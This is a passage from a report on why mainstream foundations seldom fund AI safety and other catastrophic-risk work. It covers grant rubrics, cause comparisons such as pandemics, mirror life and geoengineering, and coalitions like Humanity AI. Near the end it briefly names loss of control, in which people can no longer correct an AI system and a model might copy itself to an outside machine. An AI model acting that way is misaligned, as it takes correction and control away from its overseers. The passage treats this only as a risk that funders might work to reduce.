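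Without such results, funders of AI safety rely on proxies, such as the quality of a group's research or how much an AI company's staff seem to care about safety. Judging whether a proxy indicates progress requires forecasts about the technology and how people will behave. Campos and Schiff give the example of Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say that it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so increased the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money anyway, from other funders or by raising funds a little earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. Knowing what OpenAI went on to build doesn't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can measure.

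This uncertainty affects people inside the field as much as outsiders. Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the AI safety community, closed one of its main programmes because it seriously doubted whether the programme had done more good than harm. A foundation trustee with no background in AI is unlikely to be more certain.

But some work on rare disasters does produce results that a board can count. As the Soviet Union was breaking up, the president of the Carnegie foundation arranged for researchers who had written a report on its nuclear arsenal to meet two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, the senators then introduced a law that provided hundreds of millions of dollars to help former Soviet states decommission their stockpiles. Officials could count the weapons destroyed with this money,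 and few people would dispute that dismantling them made the world safer, even though nobody can count the wars or thefts this prevented. A foundation can therefore fund work to prevent a disaster if people broadly agree that some countable result makes the disaster less likely. AI safety has few such measures, because its experts still disagree about which work matters most.

### Other reasons to refuse

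Catastrophic-risk work also has no beneficiaries a foundation can meet. Foundation leaders feel pressure to help people in immediate need. In autumn 2025, after large federal cuts to American charities, 62% told the Center for Effective Philanthropy that their greatest challenge was balancing the current crisis with long-term work. The center's *A Sector in Crisis* (2026) reports from the same survey that nearly two-thirds had made emergency grants. It is reasonable to infer that AI safety loses out as a result. The philosophical argument over future people may matter very little here, because an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive today. But the foundation still could not name anyone its grant had saved, whereas a food bank can show it the people waiting for food.

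The shortage of technical staff has the best evidence, since foundations report it and specialist funders have the same problem. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give tens of billions of dollars and are waiting on the very few advisers able to vet the work. The post is a recruitment appeal, so its author had a reason to stress the shortage. Even so, if specialist funders cannot find experts, a health foundation that makes one AI grant a year is unlikely to hire one.

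Campos and Schiff suggest that the speed of AI progress also discourages long commitments, because a breakthrough can make a research direction or a policy obsolete. This is their own reasoning, not something donors told them. Their argument is plausible for a foundation that plans in five-year programmes, but such a foundation could also make shorter grants or fund an organisation's general costs.

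Foundation leaders report legal and political fears, but the evidence is easy to overstate. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's autumn 2025 survey, 46% were concerned about legal risks and 35% about risks to their reputation. Only 9% thought the political situation posed a significant risk to their foundation's freedom to operate, and 11% had met backlash or opposition to its mission. One leader told the Center that established foundations were moving towards "so-called noncontroversial areas of work". All of these responses concerned the federal government's actions in 2025, not AI. A nervous board may see a grant for laboratory tests as quite safe, but probably not a campaign to regulate AI companies. Some boards may also want to avoid the effective altruism label.

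Finally, trustees may assume that governments or richer donors will pay, though this is conjecture by outsiders and none of these surveys tested it. A trustee who reads that tens of billions of dollars are waiting to fund AI safety could easily conclude that her $300,000 would do more good elsewhere.

### Written scores and informal judgement

Jason Green-Lowe thinks the specialist AI safety funders have much to learn from mainstream grantmaking. He had a personal stake in the argument, because he led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that shut down after these funders turned down its requests for money. In 2025 he looked up the AI safety grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found none who had made grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. One had raised money for mainstream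 charities for a decade, three had worked at such charities for a few years, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs there.

The census relied on LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, and Coefficient has been hiring since. It also left out people who worked on other causes. Green-Lowe himself mentions Carl Robichaud, who ran nuclear security grants at Carnegie for ten years before joining Longview. But he sent the five funders a draft, and by his account none of their corrections changed the main point.

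His model of good practice comes from the five years he previously spent managing applications for homelessness funding in about 30 counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many flats as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored whatever the staff could not count, and everyone could see the results. By contrast, in its letter rejecting his group, Open Philanthropy expressed doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" and lobbying record but gave no scores or benchmarks.

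Green-Lowe argues that a written rubric makes funders decide what they value and lets other people criticise the choice. For example, he objects that Ability Central, a disability funder, gives five times as many points for having disabled people in leadership as for a clear assessment of need. He would let a funder overrule the total score if it explained why.

The comparison is less favourable to mainstream foundations than he suggests. Federal law required the homelessness procedure, so it shows how governments hand out public money. He also cites several private foundations that publish rubrics, but the interviews by Bolduc and colleagues suggest that many others decide quite informally.

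A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, but Green-Lowe's examples contradict this. The fund does score each application from −5 to +5, but its reviewers don't have to explain their scores. Another grantmaker worried that groups would try to maximize their points, for instance by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Green-Lowe proposes scoring the quality of the meetings too.

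A third grantmaker once proposed comparing projects by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided such estimates were too difficult and funders mostly had to make their best guess. This is the strongest reply, and Green-Lowe accepts its premise, since he too says funders get almost no data on which AI policy grants have worked. A rubric would make funders' guesses more consistent and easier to challenge, but it could not show that they were right.

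Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, who posts as lukeprog, wrote that generalist grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university. He named four such hires who had "moved tons of money" in their first 18 months. His examples show that newcomers can distribute money quickly, but not that they choose grants well.

Informal judgement also makes it harder to bring in mainstream donors. A programme officer who cannot assess AI tests herself could rely on a specialist funder's assessment and attach it to her board paper, but only if the specialist has written one and will share it. Longview says it includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant to its donors, which is closer to what she would need.

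### The same rubric for two grants

The rubric and scores in the table below are invented for illustration. The first applicant wants $300,000 to move 60 homeless households into flats and check whether they are still there a year later. The second is the AI testing team.

| Criterion | Maximum | Rehousing | AI tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with current programmes | 20 | 18 | 4 | 14 |
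| People helped during the grant | 20 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Measurable outcomes | 20 | 17 | 7 | 10 |
| Track record of the approach | 15 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Quality of team and budget | 15 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Lack of other funding | 10 | 4 | 7 | −3 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 36 | 43 |

The two teams are equally competent, and the AI team does better on lack of other funding. The first three criteria account for 40 of the 43 points between them.

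The AI team can improve only one of those three by itself. If it promised something countable, such as tests that two AI companies agree to run before each release, its score for measurable outcomes might rise from 7 to 14 and its total to 43. The other two depend on the foundation. If the foundation then opened an AI programme, the score for fit might rise from 4 to 18 and the total to 57, still 22 points behind. Most of the remaining gap comes from the rule that a grant must help people while it lasts.

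Suppose the foundation replaced that rule with a score for the harm each grant was expected to prevent. Rehousing might get 8 out of 20, lowering its total to 71. A reviewer who thought an AI-assisted attack fairly likely might give the tests 16, and they would win with 73. A more sceptical reviewer might give them 4, and they would lose with 61. Reviewers who disagreed about rehousing could look up how many families from the last grant still had their flats, but those who disagreed about the AI tests would have no such record.

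## Which catastrophic and emerging-technology risks suit mainstream donors

A mainstream foundation that turned down the AI testing team might happily pay for a stockpile of masks, although both grants could protect people from the same engineered virus. Masks are also useful in an ordinary flu season, and a trustee can count them. Whole causes differ in similar ways, and five tests bring out most of the difference:

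- Past event: has something happened that trustees remember and that resembles the danger?
- Early benefits: does the work help people even if the catastrophe never comes?
- Experts: do universities, academies or professional bodies that trustees already trust work on the subject?
- Measurable steps: can a funder count results along the way that most experts agree make the disaster less likely?
- Programme fit: do foundations already run programmes, such as health or science, that could take the grant?

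| Cause | Past event | Early benefits | Experts | Measurable steps | Programme fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Engineered pathogens | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Mirror-life governance | Weak | Weak | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Solar geoengineering research | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
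| Autonomous weapons | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |

The ratings are judgements about how easily a mainstream foundation could fund each cause, not how dangerous the risk is. The table leaves out nuclear security and climate mitigation, which the big foundations have funded for decades.

### Pandemics and engineered pathogens

Pandemic preparedness suits mainstream donors, in part because their trustees already know that pandemics happen. COVID-19 caused tens of millions of excess deaths over five years, according to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*. The work is also useful before the next pandemic, because a laboratory that can detect a new virus can also diagnose measles. Public health already has its own institutions, including university schools and the World Health Organization. Funders can measure progress by counting vaccine doses, or the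 days between the first case of a disease and its detection. Any foundation with a global health programme can make these grants through it.

Carl Shulman noted another advantage of focusing on disasters that humanity would survive in his 2013 conversation with GiveWell. Donors can estimate the harm from these disasters in lives and money, and so compare preventing them with buying bed nets. The value of preventing extinction depends much more on how donors value future generations.

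The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British medical research charity, helped found the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017 to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. In 2024 they and the Novo Nordisk Foundation committed $300 million to global health research, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any major international non-governmental research funders implement specific policies*. Only some of that money relates to pandemics, but this one agreement is about as large as any estimate of annual giving for the worst biological risks.

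Founders Pledge puts philanthropic funding for catastrophic biosecurity in the "tens to low hundreds of millions" of dollars a year. Much of it comes from Coefficient Giving. Its *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* says its team expects to direct more than $100 million in 2026, which would be at least a third of the total if that total is $300 million or less. Coefficient's biosecurity fund has given somewhat more than $260 million to date, so its spending is rising fast.

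Health funders mostly do not fund work on engineered pathogens. One reason may be that the best-known biological attack only loosely resembles an attack with an engineered pathogen. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. Anthrax does not spread from person to person. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), Olsiewski, who ran the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's biosecurity programme, contrasted it with flu, which kills a small portion of those infected but could reach the whole world. She added that public pressure to prevent bioterrorism fades when several years pass without a major attack.

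The early benefits depend on the project. Coefficient Giving wants to fund air filters, disinfectant vapours and stockpiles of protective equipment, which would work against natural diseases too. It also wants to fund safeguards on dangerous biotechnology. Checking customers' orders so that nobody can buy smallpox DNA by post protects people only from someone who would have misused it.

The strongest point is the available expertise, since the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, have worked on these threats for many years. Results are harder to measure. A funder can count the DNA sellers that screen their orders, and few people would deny that screening helps, but Olsiewski knew of no estimate of how likely an attack was. Without such an estimate, a funder can't tell how much a given number of screened orders reduces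 the danger.

The subject also spans two programme areas, health and security. Health officers tend to look for diseases that make people ill now, while security officers are more likely to know about missiles than about DNA. Either could take on part of the work, so the fit is partial rather than weak.

### The Sloan Foundation's two programmes

Sloan, a general-purpose foundation best known for funding science, began funding work on the threat of biological weapons before they were in the news. Its biosecurity programme spent $44.1 million from 2000 to 2010, according to the foundation. That averaged about $4.4 million a year, roughly 6% of the $75 million Sloan gave annually. In 2026 alone, Coefficient expects to spend more than twice the programme's total.

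Olsiewski's team studied the field, vetted possible grantees and invited proposals from a few. The early grants were for preparedness. Sloan helped develop Ready.gov, the American government's advice to the public on emergencies, and worked with engineers on better air filtration for large buildings. It also paid for Interpol to train police forces to deal with bioterrorism, and funded the centre that is now at Johns Hopkins. Other grants dealt with the conduct of scientific research. The most influential was probably for the National Academies' Fink report, which identified kinds of experiment that could be dangerous and argued for a culture of responsibility among researchers.

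Olsiewski said the government wrote guidance on tracking sales of dangerous DNA partly because of Sloan's work, and that the programme helped to get the FBI involved with amateur biologists. Sloan's larger claim is less convincing. The foundation links its success in drawing attention to biological threats with a rise of more than 2,000% in federal biodefence funding between 2000 and 2010. The attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters happened in the same period, and would surely have produced most of that increase without help from any foundation.

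The programme ended on schedule. Apart from a few long-running programmes, Sloan usually funds a field for about ten years and then moves on, so the closure does not show that the trustees were disappointed. But the effect on the field was much the same as if they had been, particularly because Carnegie and MacArthur had also funded biosecurity and had stopped by 2013. Many of Sloan's grantees continued their work with other funding.

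Sloan left the subject gradually. In 2005 it had begun a second, smaller programme on synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms. Sloan Foundation's *Synthetic Biology* records nearly $10 million in grants before that programme closed in 2014. Grantees included the J. Craig Venter Institute, which set out options for controlling DNA synthesis, and the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Olsiewski (2009) wrote that one of the programme's aims was to create a group of young scholars working on the field's ethics and policy.

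The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, used its share to track the new science and check whether existing rules covered it. Its closing report (Wilson Center, 2016) said it had found gaps in American regulation and proposed ways to close them, and thanked Olsiewski for starting the work. The programme seems to have depended a good deal on this one officer. It also shows how a funder can withdraw considerately, since Sloan's last grants supported a forum at the National Academy of Sciences, a leadership course and a plan for a permanent institute.

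### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might not eat it, so it could infect many species and spread through the environment.

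No one has made a mirror bacterium, so advocates have no past event to cite. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks* at a National Academies workshop, described 38 researchers who concluded in 2024 that making one might be possible in 10 to 30 years. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they were safe, but that research continue on separate mirror molecules, which could make useful medicines. The early benefits of governance are weak because it aims to stop something that offers the public little anyway.

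But few causes have better experts behind them. The group included George Church of Harvard, the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and the immunologist Yasmine Belkaid, president of the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Her institute hosted a conference on the subject, and the National Academies held a workshop in September 2025. Both institutions have a standing that the AI safety field has mostly lacked.

The first money for work on mirror life came from inside effective altruism. Someone on Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team suggested looking into the subject, according to Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding work by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, that included mirror life. According to Coefficient Giving's page *James Wagstaff*, Wagstaff left its staff in 2024 to set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and returned in January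 2026. The fund partnered with the Institut Pasteur on the Paris conference and sponsored the National Academies workshop.

Some support has come from outside the movement. Sloan Foundation's *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund* records a 2024 grant to the fund for scientist-led discussions of the threat from mirror bacteria. A science programme can easily pay for such meetings, but trying to stop a line of research is further from its usual work, so the fit is partial. Founders Pledge has also supported the fund, and its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* presented a September 2026 summit in Singapore as the best near-term chance to build support for a ban on the mirror ribosome, the part a cell would need to make mirror proteins. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie foundation, helped to organise the summit.

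Mainstream research funders could also help by refusing to fund work that leads towards mirror bacteria, and writing such a policy would cost a foundation almost nothing. The RAND Forecasting Initiative noted that none of the major international private funders had yet adopted a policy restricting mirror-biology research or requiring oversight of it. Counting the funders that have one would measure progress, but only partly, because a government or company could still do the work.

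Some diplomats worry about the opposite mistake. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from GESDA, a Geneva organisation that tries to prepare governments for new science, pointed out that public concern has focused on an organism that may never exist, while mirror molecules have promising uses now. A badly drawn rule could delay those uses.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering is the clearest case of an emerging-technology cause that mainstream donors lead. Donors gave it $102 million through 2025 and have committed another $101 million for later years, according to a count by SRM360, a nonprofit that covers the subject (*Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?*, 2026). The Simons Foundation and the Quadrature Climate Foundation have each spent or committed about $50 million. Coefficient is third among philanthropic donors with $16.7 million, or 8% of the combined total,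 a far smaller share than it has in AI safety.

All of these counts are incomplete. *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026), a critical report by the German political foundation Heinrich Böll, found more than $128 million from all sources between 2020 and 2025. Less than half of the payments it counted have a known value, and it estimates that the real amount is at least three to four times higher. SRM360 found $214 million in 2021–2025. Both counts show a steep rise and list Simons and Quadrature among the main donors.

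Fit with existing programmes probably explains much of this. Simons funds science, and its Mathematics and Physical Sciences division runs the grants. In June 2024 the Simons Foundation (2024) announced 14 projects on basic questions about cooling the planet, including hazardous side effects. The latest call, described in Simons Foundation's *Solar Radiation Management*, closed to first applications in October 2026. It offers up to 13 awards of up to $1.5 million each over three years, starting in August 2027, for work such as testing particles in the laboratory and improving climate models. An officer who funds physics can judge this work without expertise in catastrophic risk.

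Quadrature, which a hedge fund's founders set up in 2019, gives almost entirely to climate work. It granted the University of Chicago $5 million over three years to study the practicalities of cooling the planet with sulphate particles. After a Californian city stopped an outdoor experiment on a museum ship, Quadrature said it would continue to fund geoengineering. Geoengineering made up less than 5% of its $930 million portfolio, according to Scientific American's *Canceled Experiment to Block the Sun Won't Stop Rich Donors from Trying*. A small set of controversial grants is presumably easier to defend when the other 95% goes to cutting and removing emissions.

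The other ratings are more mixed. Geoengineering has never caused a disaster, but trustees remember the heatwaves and floods that make people consider it. Better climate models would be useful even if nobody tried to cool the planet. Atmospheric science has respected university departments. Funders can count findings about particles and clouds, but people disagree about whether the findings make the world safer. Opponents fear that a cheap way to cool the planet would weaken the will to cut emissions, while supporters say governments need to know the side effects before anyone tries it.

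Mainstream donors lead on this cause although it scores only slightly higher than engineered pathogens, and the ratings differ only on programme fit. Two causes are too few to establish which test matters most, but the comparison is consistent with evidence from foundation staff, who often turn down work because it lies outside their areas.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Drones have made the idea familiar, although no such weapon has yet caused a global disaster. A rule that kept people in charge of each strike could have strong early benefits, because it would protect civilians in current wars. Donors would also find well-known experts in the field, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has called for binding limits. Funders can count the governments that support a treaty, but compliance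 is hard to check because whether a drone can attack on its own depends on its software, which inspectors may never see.

The work fits naturally within human rights and peace programmes, but few programme officers work internationally. Founders Pledge funds what it calls confidence-building measures for military AI, which are steps that make rival armies less likely to misread each other. It also funds backchannel diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks between people close to rival governments. All donors together give just $1–4 million a year to such talks involving the United States. Backchannel diplomacy is only a neighbouring field, but its funding gives an idea of the scale. One mainstream foundation giving $4 million a year could at least double that funding.

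### The Skoll Global Threats Fund

Jeff Skoll, the first president of eBay, tried to address climate change, pandemics, water scarcity, nuclear proliferation and conflict in the Middle East through one organisation, the Skoll Global Threats Fund. When the fund announced its first grants, it had a budget of $100 million for three to five years. The money lasted about eight years, and the fund closed at the end of 2017.

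The Skoll Global Threats Fund defined a global threat broadly. According to Devex's profile, *Skoll Global Threats Fund*, a threat had to be one that no country could solve alone and that could kill or disable very large numbers of people or badly disrupt economies or societies. Advanced AI could have met that definition, but the fund chose five problems that diplomats, doctors or climate scientists already worked on. Open Philanthropy found from the fund's tax filing that it made about $10 million in grants in 2011, primarily on climate change, the most familiar of the five causes to donors at the time.

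Giving Evidence's *What the Skoll Global Threats Fund learnt with its $100 million* (2017), a review of the fund's closing report, describes several false starts. The staff first looked for solutions that would work for all five threats, then gave up and tackled them separately. They closed the Middle East programme after a few years because it was unlikely to have "any measurable impact in the near term". The reviewer admitted that being a friend of that programme's director, who had given a different account of the closure, probably influenced the review.

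The review's main criticism is that Skoll had set an impossible task. He wanted quick, measurable progress, but the talks that ended Colombia's civil conflict took four years and showed little visible progress until they succeeded. The fund also lost time because the threat experts it hired had to learn philanthropy. It might have done much better with a longer deadline.

Its budget was also small. Spread evenly over five threats and eight years, $100 million comes to $2.5 million per threat per year, little more than half of what Sloan spent annually on biosecurity alone. The common strategy may therefore have failed more because of its small budget than because it combined risks.

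After the fund closed, its pandemic work became an independent organisation, Ending Pandemics, and its climate work became the Climate Advocacy Lab. The peace and security grants went back to Skoll's main foundation, the Skoll Foundation. Most of the work continued elsewhere, but no new programme on "global threats" replaced the fund. In 2021 the Skoll Foundation named pandemic prevention and stronger health systems as one of its five priorities. *The Skoll Foundation broadens its strategy beyond social entrepreneurs* (Cheney, 2021) reports the chief executive's view that COVID-19 had sped up changes already under way, and that the fund had taught the foundation to look for people who could see a whole system. This history gives fundraisers a reason to offer each donor the one risk that its staff understand.

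### Four parts of AI risk

AI risk can be divided in the same way. Skilled criminals or governments could use AI for cyberattacks, and someone could use it to make a biological weapon. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct an AI system. In a concentration of power, a small group, such as a company's leaders or a ruling party, uses AI to do work that once needed many willing people, and so escapes the checks those people provided.

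| Part of AI risk | Past event | Early benefits | Experts | Measurable steps | Programme fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| Biological misuse | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Loss of control | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Concentration of power | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Strong |

Cyberattack does best on the first four tests. In 2017 the WannaCry attack made British hospitals cancel thousands of appointments without using AI. Better defences would stop ordinary criminals today, computer security is an established profession, and a funder can check how many hospitals have fixed a known flaw or how fast they recover in a drill. The fit is only partial because security programmes have traditionally dealt with states and weapons, but a health foundation could still pay to protect hospitals.

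Biological misuse gets the same ratings as engineered pathogens, for the same reasons. Coefficient Giving warns that AI could lower the barriers for people who want new biological weapons. A health programme could pay for clean indoor air, and a security programme for screening DNA orders. Neither is an obvious funder of tests on the AI models themselves, so the $300,000 proposal would still be hard to fund.

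The risk of concentrated power suits democracy programmes. Trustees know of many cases in which a small group took over a state, although none involved AI, so the precedent is only partial. Independent courts, a free press and limits on surveillance are valuable whatever happens with AI. Constitutional lawyers and political scientists are easy to find. A funder can count the laws and court rulings it helped to bring about, but a country can pass good laws and still lose its democracy. Some boards would hesitate to fund work that accuses a powerful company or a sitting government.

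Loss of control over AI is the risk that suits mainstream donors least. No past disaster clearly resembles it, and many people first encountered the idea in science fiction. Research on it has some near-term benefits, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product, but a trustee may reasonably expect AI companies to pay for that themselves. Several of the most eminent AI researchers take the danger very seriously, while others dismiss it. Researchers also disagree about which results would show progress. A foundation's science programme is the closest fit, but its officers would have trouble judging the proposals.

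The risks that best suit mainstream donors are cyberattack and concentration of power, followed by biological misuse. A foundation could fund work on any of the three without accepting that AI might end humanity.

### Whether the fundable parts matter most

The obvious objection is that these tests favor work that is easy to fund, while the greatest danger may lie elsewhere. Shulman's view that people could recover from a nuclear war, but perhaps not from an AI catastrophe, supports this objection. On that view, loss of control matters most, but it is also what mainstream donors are least likely to fund work on.

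How much this should worry a donor depends on both the size of the danger and what the money can achieve. Suppose that loss of control accounts for 60% of the expected harm from AI and cyberattack for 10%. If $10 million reduced the danger from cyberattack by a tenth, it would remove 1% of the total expected harm. The same sum would have to reduce the danger from loss of control by about 1.7% to do as much good. But if a donor cares so much about extinction that the shares become 95% and 1%, reducing the danger from loss of control by about 0.1% would be enough. Nobody can measure the real numbers, so people who disagree about extinction will keep disagreeing about where the money should go.

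There is better evidence that donors choose the easy part of a cause. Simons excludes social science and field experiments that release particles from its geoengineering grants, so it will fund research on what the particles do but not on who should decide whether to use them. Similarly, a foundation that models its programme on the anthrax attack it remembers will prepare for a disease that does not spread between people.

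The objection is weaker where one measure protects against several dangers. Filtered air protects people whether a pathogen came from a bat, a terrorist or an AI system that had escaped control. Strong computer security at an AI company makes it harder for thieves to steal a model, and should also make it harder for the model to copy itself to an outside machine. A foundation that doubts AI systems will escape control could fund either measure on ordinary health or security grounds and still reduce that danger.

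Other fundable work overlaps much less. Neither backup systems for hospitals nor most work on courts and elections would do much to make an AI model obey its developers. A mainstream foundation that would otherwise have spent nothing on AI still does some good by funding such work. But counting these grants in a single total for AI risk would make the field look larger and less dependent on Coefficient, even though researchers working on loss of control would still have the same few donors to ask.

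## What mainstream foundations fund when they fund AI

Mainstream foundations mostly fund AI work in subjects they already know. A programme officer who has supported teachers' groups for years can, for example, pay one of them to write rules for AI in schools, and she needs no new programme or technical training to do so.

Some of the largest sums pay for AI as a tool. The Gates Foundation, Ballmer Group and other funders plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for people such as public defenders, parole officers and social workers, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025). Rockefeller Foundation's *As World Leaders Gather at the UN* announced an institute in the Global South, backed by Rockefeller and Schmidt Philanthropies, to show that AI can create opportunity. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants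 are similar. Campos and Schiff think "AI for good" projects may be the most prominent form AI takes in philanthropy. These grants help charities and public services use AI, and are not meant to make AI itself safer. Public-interest AI is closer to AI safety because it starts from the technology's effects on people.

### The 2017 fund and the 2023 pledge

In January 2017 a group of donors formed the $27 million Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists $10 million each from Omidyar Network, the giving organisation of eBay's founder, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each. The two internet entrepreneurs therefore supplied about three-quarters of the money,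 and the two older foundations, Knight and Hewlett, supplied less than a quarter.

The donors to the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund wanted social scientists, philosophers, lawyers and faith leaders to shape AI alongside engineers. They worried about hidden algorithms that choose the news people see, the loans they can get and the jobs they do. The first $7.6 million went to the MIT Media Lab, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and seven smaller projects. This round concentrated on media, criminal justice and autonomous vehicles, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. Open Philanthropy had started its AI programme only the year before, with different experts and different dangers in mind.

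In November 2023 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Packard and Open Society, announced more than $200 million for AI in the public interest. Kamala Harris, then the US Vice President, presented the pledge during the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Most of the money apparently was not new, and the ten had in effect agreed only to coordinate. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten foundations commit to progress on AI in the public interest* described the members as "already investing" that amount, and Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported that they had not said how much more they would spend.

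The foundations chose five priorities: democracy and rights, useful innovation, workers, accountability for AI companies, and international rules. The fourth included "interpretability", AI safety researchers' term for working out what happens inside a model. But the work described under that priority in the Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* is mostly about racial, social and economic bias, companies' openness, and monopoly power in the technology industry. Someone searching grant descriptions for safety keywords could easily mistake this work for technical safety research.

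### Humanity AI

In October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. Ford, MacArthur, Packard, Kapor, Mozilla and Omidyar Network had already joined the 2023 pledge. The other four were Mellon and Doris Duke, which support the arts and humanities; Lumina, which funds education after high school; and the Siegel Family Endowment, which is interested in fairer technology.

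The MacArthur Foundation listed five areas for the coalition: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants in at least one. Mellon could therefore meet its commitment by funding only artists and universities, and Lumina by funding only colleges. This probably made the coalition much easier to assemble, since no board had to accept a new cause.

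Of the five areas, security sounds closest to catastrophic risk. The launch announcement mentioned public worries about national security, but its examples under the security heading were driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which regulators and consumer groups already work on.

The $500 million includes both the grants members make themselves, in areas they have chosen, and their contributions to a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. By September 2026 the pooled fund had announced about $18 million, less than 4% of the total. The rest is either still to come or in the members' own grant lists, where outsiders will have trouble telling it from money the foundations would have spent anyway. Unlike the 2023 pledge, the launch promised "new investments".

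The commitment averages $100 million a year, or $10 million per member. Ford expects to award about $700 million in grants in 2027, so a $10 million share would be about 1.4% of its giving that year.

The pooled fund made its first awards, worth $8 million, in May 2026. In September Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million call for proposals from American nonprofits, with a deadline of 21 October. It covers education, labour and the economy, and the humanities, arts and culture, but not democracy or security. The *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million for up to three years. Projects must be "community-led", meaning the people most affected by the technology set the goals and drive the work. For example, a coalition of teachers might hold an assembly to write guidelines for AI in schools, or workers might organise against AI surveillance.

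The AI testing team's request for $300,000 would be within the allowed range, and the call invites proposals for evaluations and audits. But the funder would have to turn the team down, however good its work was, because biological weapons fall outside all three areas, no particular community would lead the tests, and the call excludes projects that are mainly research.

Humanity AI also gives priority to projects that use open models, which anyone can download and run, over projects that use models a company controls. This makes sense for funders who want communities to own their technology, but some people in AI safety see a danger in open models. OpenAI originally planned to share its technology freely, and according to Campos and Schiff it changed its mind partly for fear of what malicious people might do with it. The danger depends on what the model can do, and a small model that a museum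 uses to sort its archive is unlikely to worry anyone.

### The first grants by purpose

The May 2026 awards are a small sample for checking how much of this work concerns catastrophic risk. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the fullest published version of the coalition's release, describes ten grants of $500,000 and one of $3 million. The $3 million grant funds AI Civics, which will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use and govern AI. The release gives the number of grantees as 12, presumably because Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America share AI Civics. Mellon's version names only nine of the smaller grants, as examples, and Omidyar Network's names only seven, which may be why other accounts give different numbers.

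The table puts each award in one category, according to the main purpose given in Ford's version. An award counts as catastrophic-risk work if that purpose mentions death or serious harm on a global scale, loss of control over AI, or the use of AI in biological, nuclear or large-scale cyber attacks.

| Main purpose | Recipients | Awards | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public voice in decisions about AI | AI Civics, Distributed AI Research Institute | 2 | 3.5 |
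| Rights and accountability for harm | AI Now Institute, Center for Democracy and Technology, Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | 3 | 1.5 |
| General policy research and discussion | Council on Foreign Relations, Partnership on AI | 2 | 1.0 |
| Economy | TechEquity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Education | Student Defense | 1 | 0.5 |
| Journalism | Pulitzer Center | 1 | 0.5 |
| Arts and memory | Kinfolk Tech | 1 | 0.5 |
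| Catastrophic risk | None | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 11 | 8.0 |

None of the 11 awards meets the rule for catastrophic risk. Some of the other classifications are debatable. For example, AI Now works on labour, climate and government, and could be counted under the economy. The two general policy awards might also pay for some work on severe risks. The Council on Foreign Relations will study "consequential AI issues facing the U.S. and the world", which will probably cover weapons. Counting both awards in full would put catastrophic risk at $1 million, or an eighth of the money.

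Eleven grants are too few to show that these foundations never fund such work. If 10% of all their AI grants concerned catastrophic risk, a random sample of 11 would still contain none about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). At a true share of 24%, this would happen about one time in 20. The sample is also not random, because one pooled fund chose all 11 grants, which make up 1.6% of the $500 million. A member with a security programme might make quite different grants on its own.

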